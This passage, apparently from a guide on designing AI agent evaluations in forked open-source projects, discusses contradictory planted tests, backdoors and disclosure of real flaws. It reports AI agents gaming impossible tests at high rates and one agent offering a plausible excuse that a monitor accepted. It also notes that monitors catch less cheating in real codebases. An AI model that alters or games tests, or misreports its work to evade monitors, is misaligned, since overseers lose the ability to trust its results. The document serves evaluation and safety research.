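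Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, describes how the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) then arranged to report the findings to the projects. It brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which chose the security company Ada Logics to check every finding before a maintainer saw it. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues in projects that included curl, shadowsocks-libev and the web server library Mongoose. The two accounts don't explain why their totals differ.

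Not all 27 were security problems that still needed fixing. Developers had already repaired some since the competition, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found one that the project hadn't yet fixed. Others weren't security flaws by the project's own definition. For example, Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts the program), so an input that only causes an exception doesn't count.

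The organisers reported the real flaws privately to the maintainers, with an input that triggered each one and advice on fixing it. They kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

Anyone who forks a project takes on the same responsibility. In a test of conduct it is easier to neglect, because an agent may mention a genuine flaw in passing while the testers are looking for something else. They need to search the transcripts for such remarks and hold back any transcript that describes an unfixed flaw. Before contacting anyone, they should check three things:

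1. Does the flaw occur in a clean copy of the base commit? If not, it came from the planting.
2. Does it occur in the current upstream version? If the base commit is old, the developers may have fixed it already.
3. Does the project treat this kind of problem as a security flaw?

Unplanned defects can also distort the results. Suppose testers plant a backdoor and measure how often the agent tells the user about it. The agent finds an unplanned memory error first, reports it carefully and stops without ever seeing the backdoor. If the testers count only reports of the backdoor, the agent appears to have kept quiet about it. If they ask a judge model whether the agent reported "a security flaw", the agent appears to have reported the backdoor. Testers who don't know about the memory error might also conclude that the agent made it up.

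The contradictory test has a similar problem. If the tick function has a real rounding bug, an agent might fix it clumsily, changing the result from 4 to 5 and passing the planted test without intending to cheat.

Testers can estimate how much a project's existing flaws affect the results by running the same agent on the same fork without the planted element. If the agent reports some flaw in 15% of those runs, a rate of 18% with a planted backdoor is weak evidence that it found the backdoor. Testers still need to read the reports, because a real flaw can distract the agent from the planted one without changing the overall rate.

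### Changing one line of a test

*ImpossibleBench*, a propensity test, plants something much smaller. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model either changed an expected result in an existing test or duplicated a check within the test and gave the copy a different expected result.

The instructions to Sonnet 4 covered several items on the consistency list. It had to make the change in one place, add no comments, and preferably not put the contradictory line right next to the original. The altered line therefore sits in a real test that already has a name, layout and purpose.

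Even so, some of the results fit poorly. In Django, a test called `test_options_non_deprecated_keys_preferred` now expected the deprecated setting to take precedence, which contradicted its name. The contradiction makes the mistake easier to spot, but it also makes an agent's decision to satisfy the test harder to excuse.

In another case, the altered test may not have fully contradicted the task. The Astropy task asked for an error about a missing attribute instead of one about the property that used it, and the altered test required the message to match both names. Such a check only looks for each name somewhere in the message, so an error that mentioned both could pass, arguably without violating the request. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the developers' own fix failed the altered test, but another honest fix might still have passed.

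ImpossibleBench's instructions were a clearer sign to agents that they were being evaluated than its tests were. ImpossibleBench warned agents that some tests might be "logically flawed" and told them to stop if they found one. In the version with a full set of tools, it also introduced the test command as the one that would run "for evaluation". It didn't measure whether agents suspected an evaluation, but its prompts gave them good reason to, however well the altered line fitted.

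Models still cheated often. When a test contained the duplicated check, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. With looser instructions, GPT-5's rate rose to 66% and Opus 4.1's to 55%.

The same method produced much less cheating on short, self-contained programming problems. When Sonnet 4 changed an expected result in these problems, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of them, compared with 76% in the real projects. The real codebases might explain the difference, but so might the additional tools and different instructions that agents had in those projects. On the small problems with a duplicated check, changing only the wording of the instructions moved GPT-5's rate between 92% and 1%.

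Agents also cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks. Testers therefore don't need a difficult host task to tempt agents to cheat, and agents get stuck less often on an easy one.

Real projects also made the cheating harder to recognise. Two Claude models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of it on the small problems but only 42–65% in the real projects. In the Django case above, Opus 4.1 made the deprecated setting take precedence and said this preserved backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Mature projects do keep old behaviour for this reason, so forking one can make such an excuse believable.

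### Later results

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used ImpossibleBench to study how training changes gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released publicly. After they trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the small ImpossibleBench problems, but only slightly on the altered SWE-bench tasks. The benchmark can therefore detect a tendency that training has introduced, though in this case the tendency was less clear on the real projects than on the small problems.

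There appear to be no published ImpossibleBench scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, both from 2026, but related tests give some idea of how newer models behave. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes it as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

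*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that an agent can also complete honestly. Average cheating rates for seven agents ranged from 20.8% for a Kimi model to 76.1% for a Claude Opus model. The Kimi model's rate rises to 46.8% when counting only runs in which it engaged with the task, so its low average was due in large part to runs that did not get far enough to cheat. Adding a rule about what made a solution valid lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8% but barely changed the Claude Opus model's.

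Rule violations are much less common when nobody has planted anything. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for them among tasks that models had apparently passed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an ordinary capability test. It found violations in 10 of 78 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 of 67 for Fable 5.1 and none of 68 for GPT-6 Astra. These models usually had an honest way to pass, so the figures don't show what they would do without one.

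### One line or a whole feature?

The altered test and the invented protocol are close to opposite extremes:

| | One altered line in a test | A whole invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| What testers must write | The line | Code, documentation, tests and a reason for the feature |
| What the project supplies | The surrounding test, its name and its purpose | Little beyond a style to imitate |
| What may give it away | A conflict with the test's name or with code the model remembers | Upstream has no such feature |
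| What it can test | Whether an agent reports a wrong test or games it | Whether an agent reports, ignores or uses a backdoor |
| What testers must check | That the test fails for the intended reason, even after an honest fix | That the flaw works, and that the feature makes sense to a reader |

For a contradictory test, the single line is clearly better. It takes little work, agrees with most of the project automatically, and doesn't need hiding, because the agent is supposed to see it fail. But it doesn't make the whole scenario convincing. The judge in Kissane and colleagues' study usually picked out their impossible-test scenarios, even with real code, prompts and tools.

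A line in a test can't give an agent access to something it shouldn't use, so some scenarios need a larger planted element. This can be a change to existing code rather than a new feature. For example, testers who want a security flaw in a fork of curl could remove the length check on a header that curl already reads. The change might be three lines long, in a commit described as a simplification. It would need a believable author and would have to pass the existing tests, but testers wouldn't have to invent a protocol, document it or explain why curl supports it.
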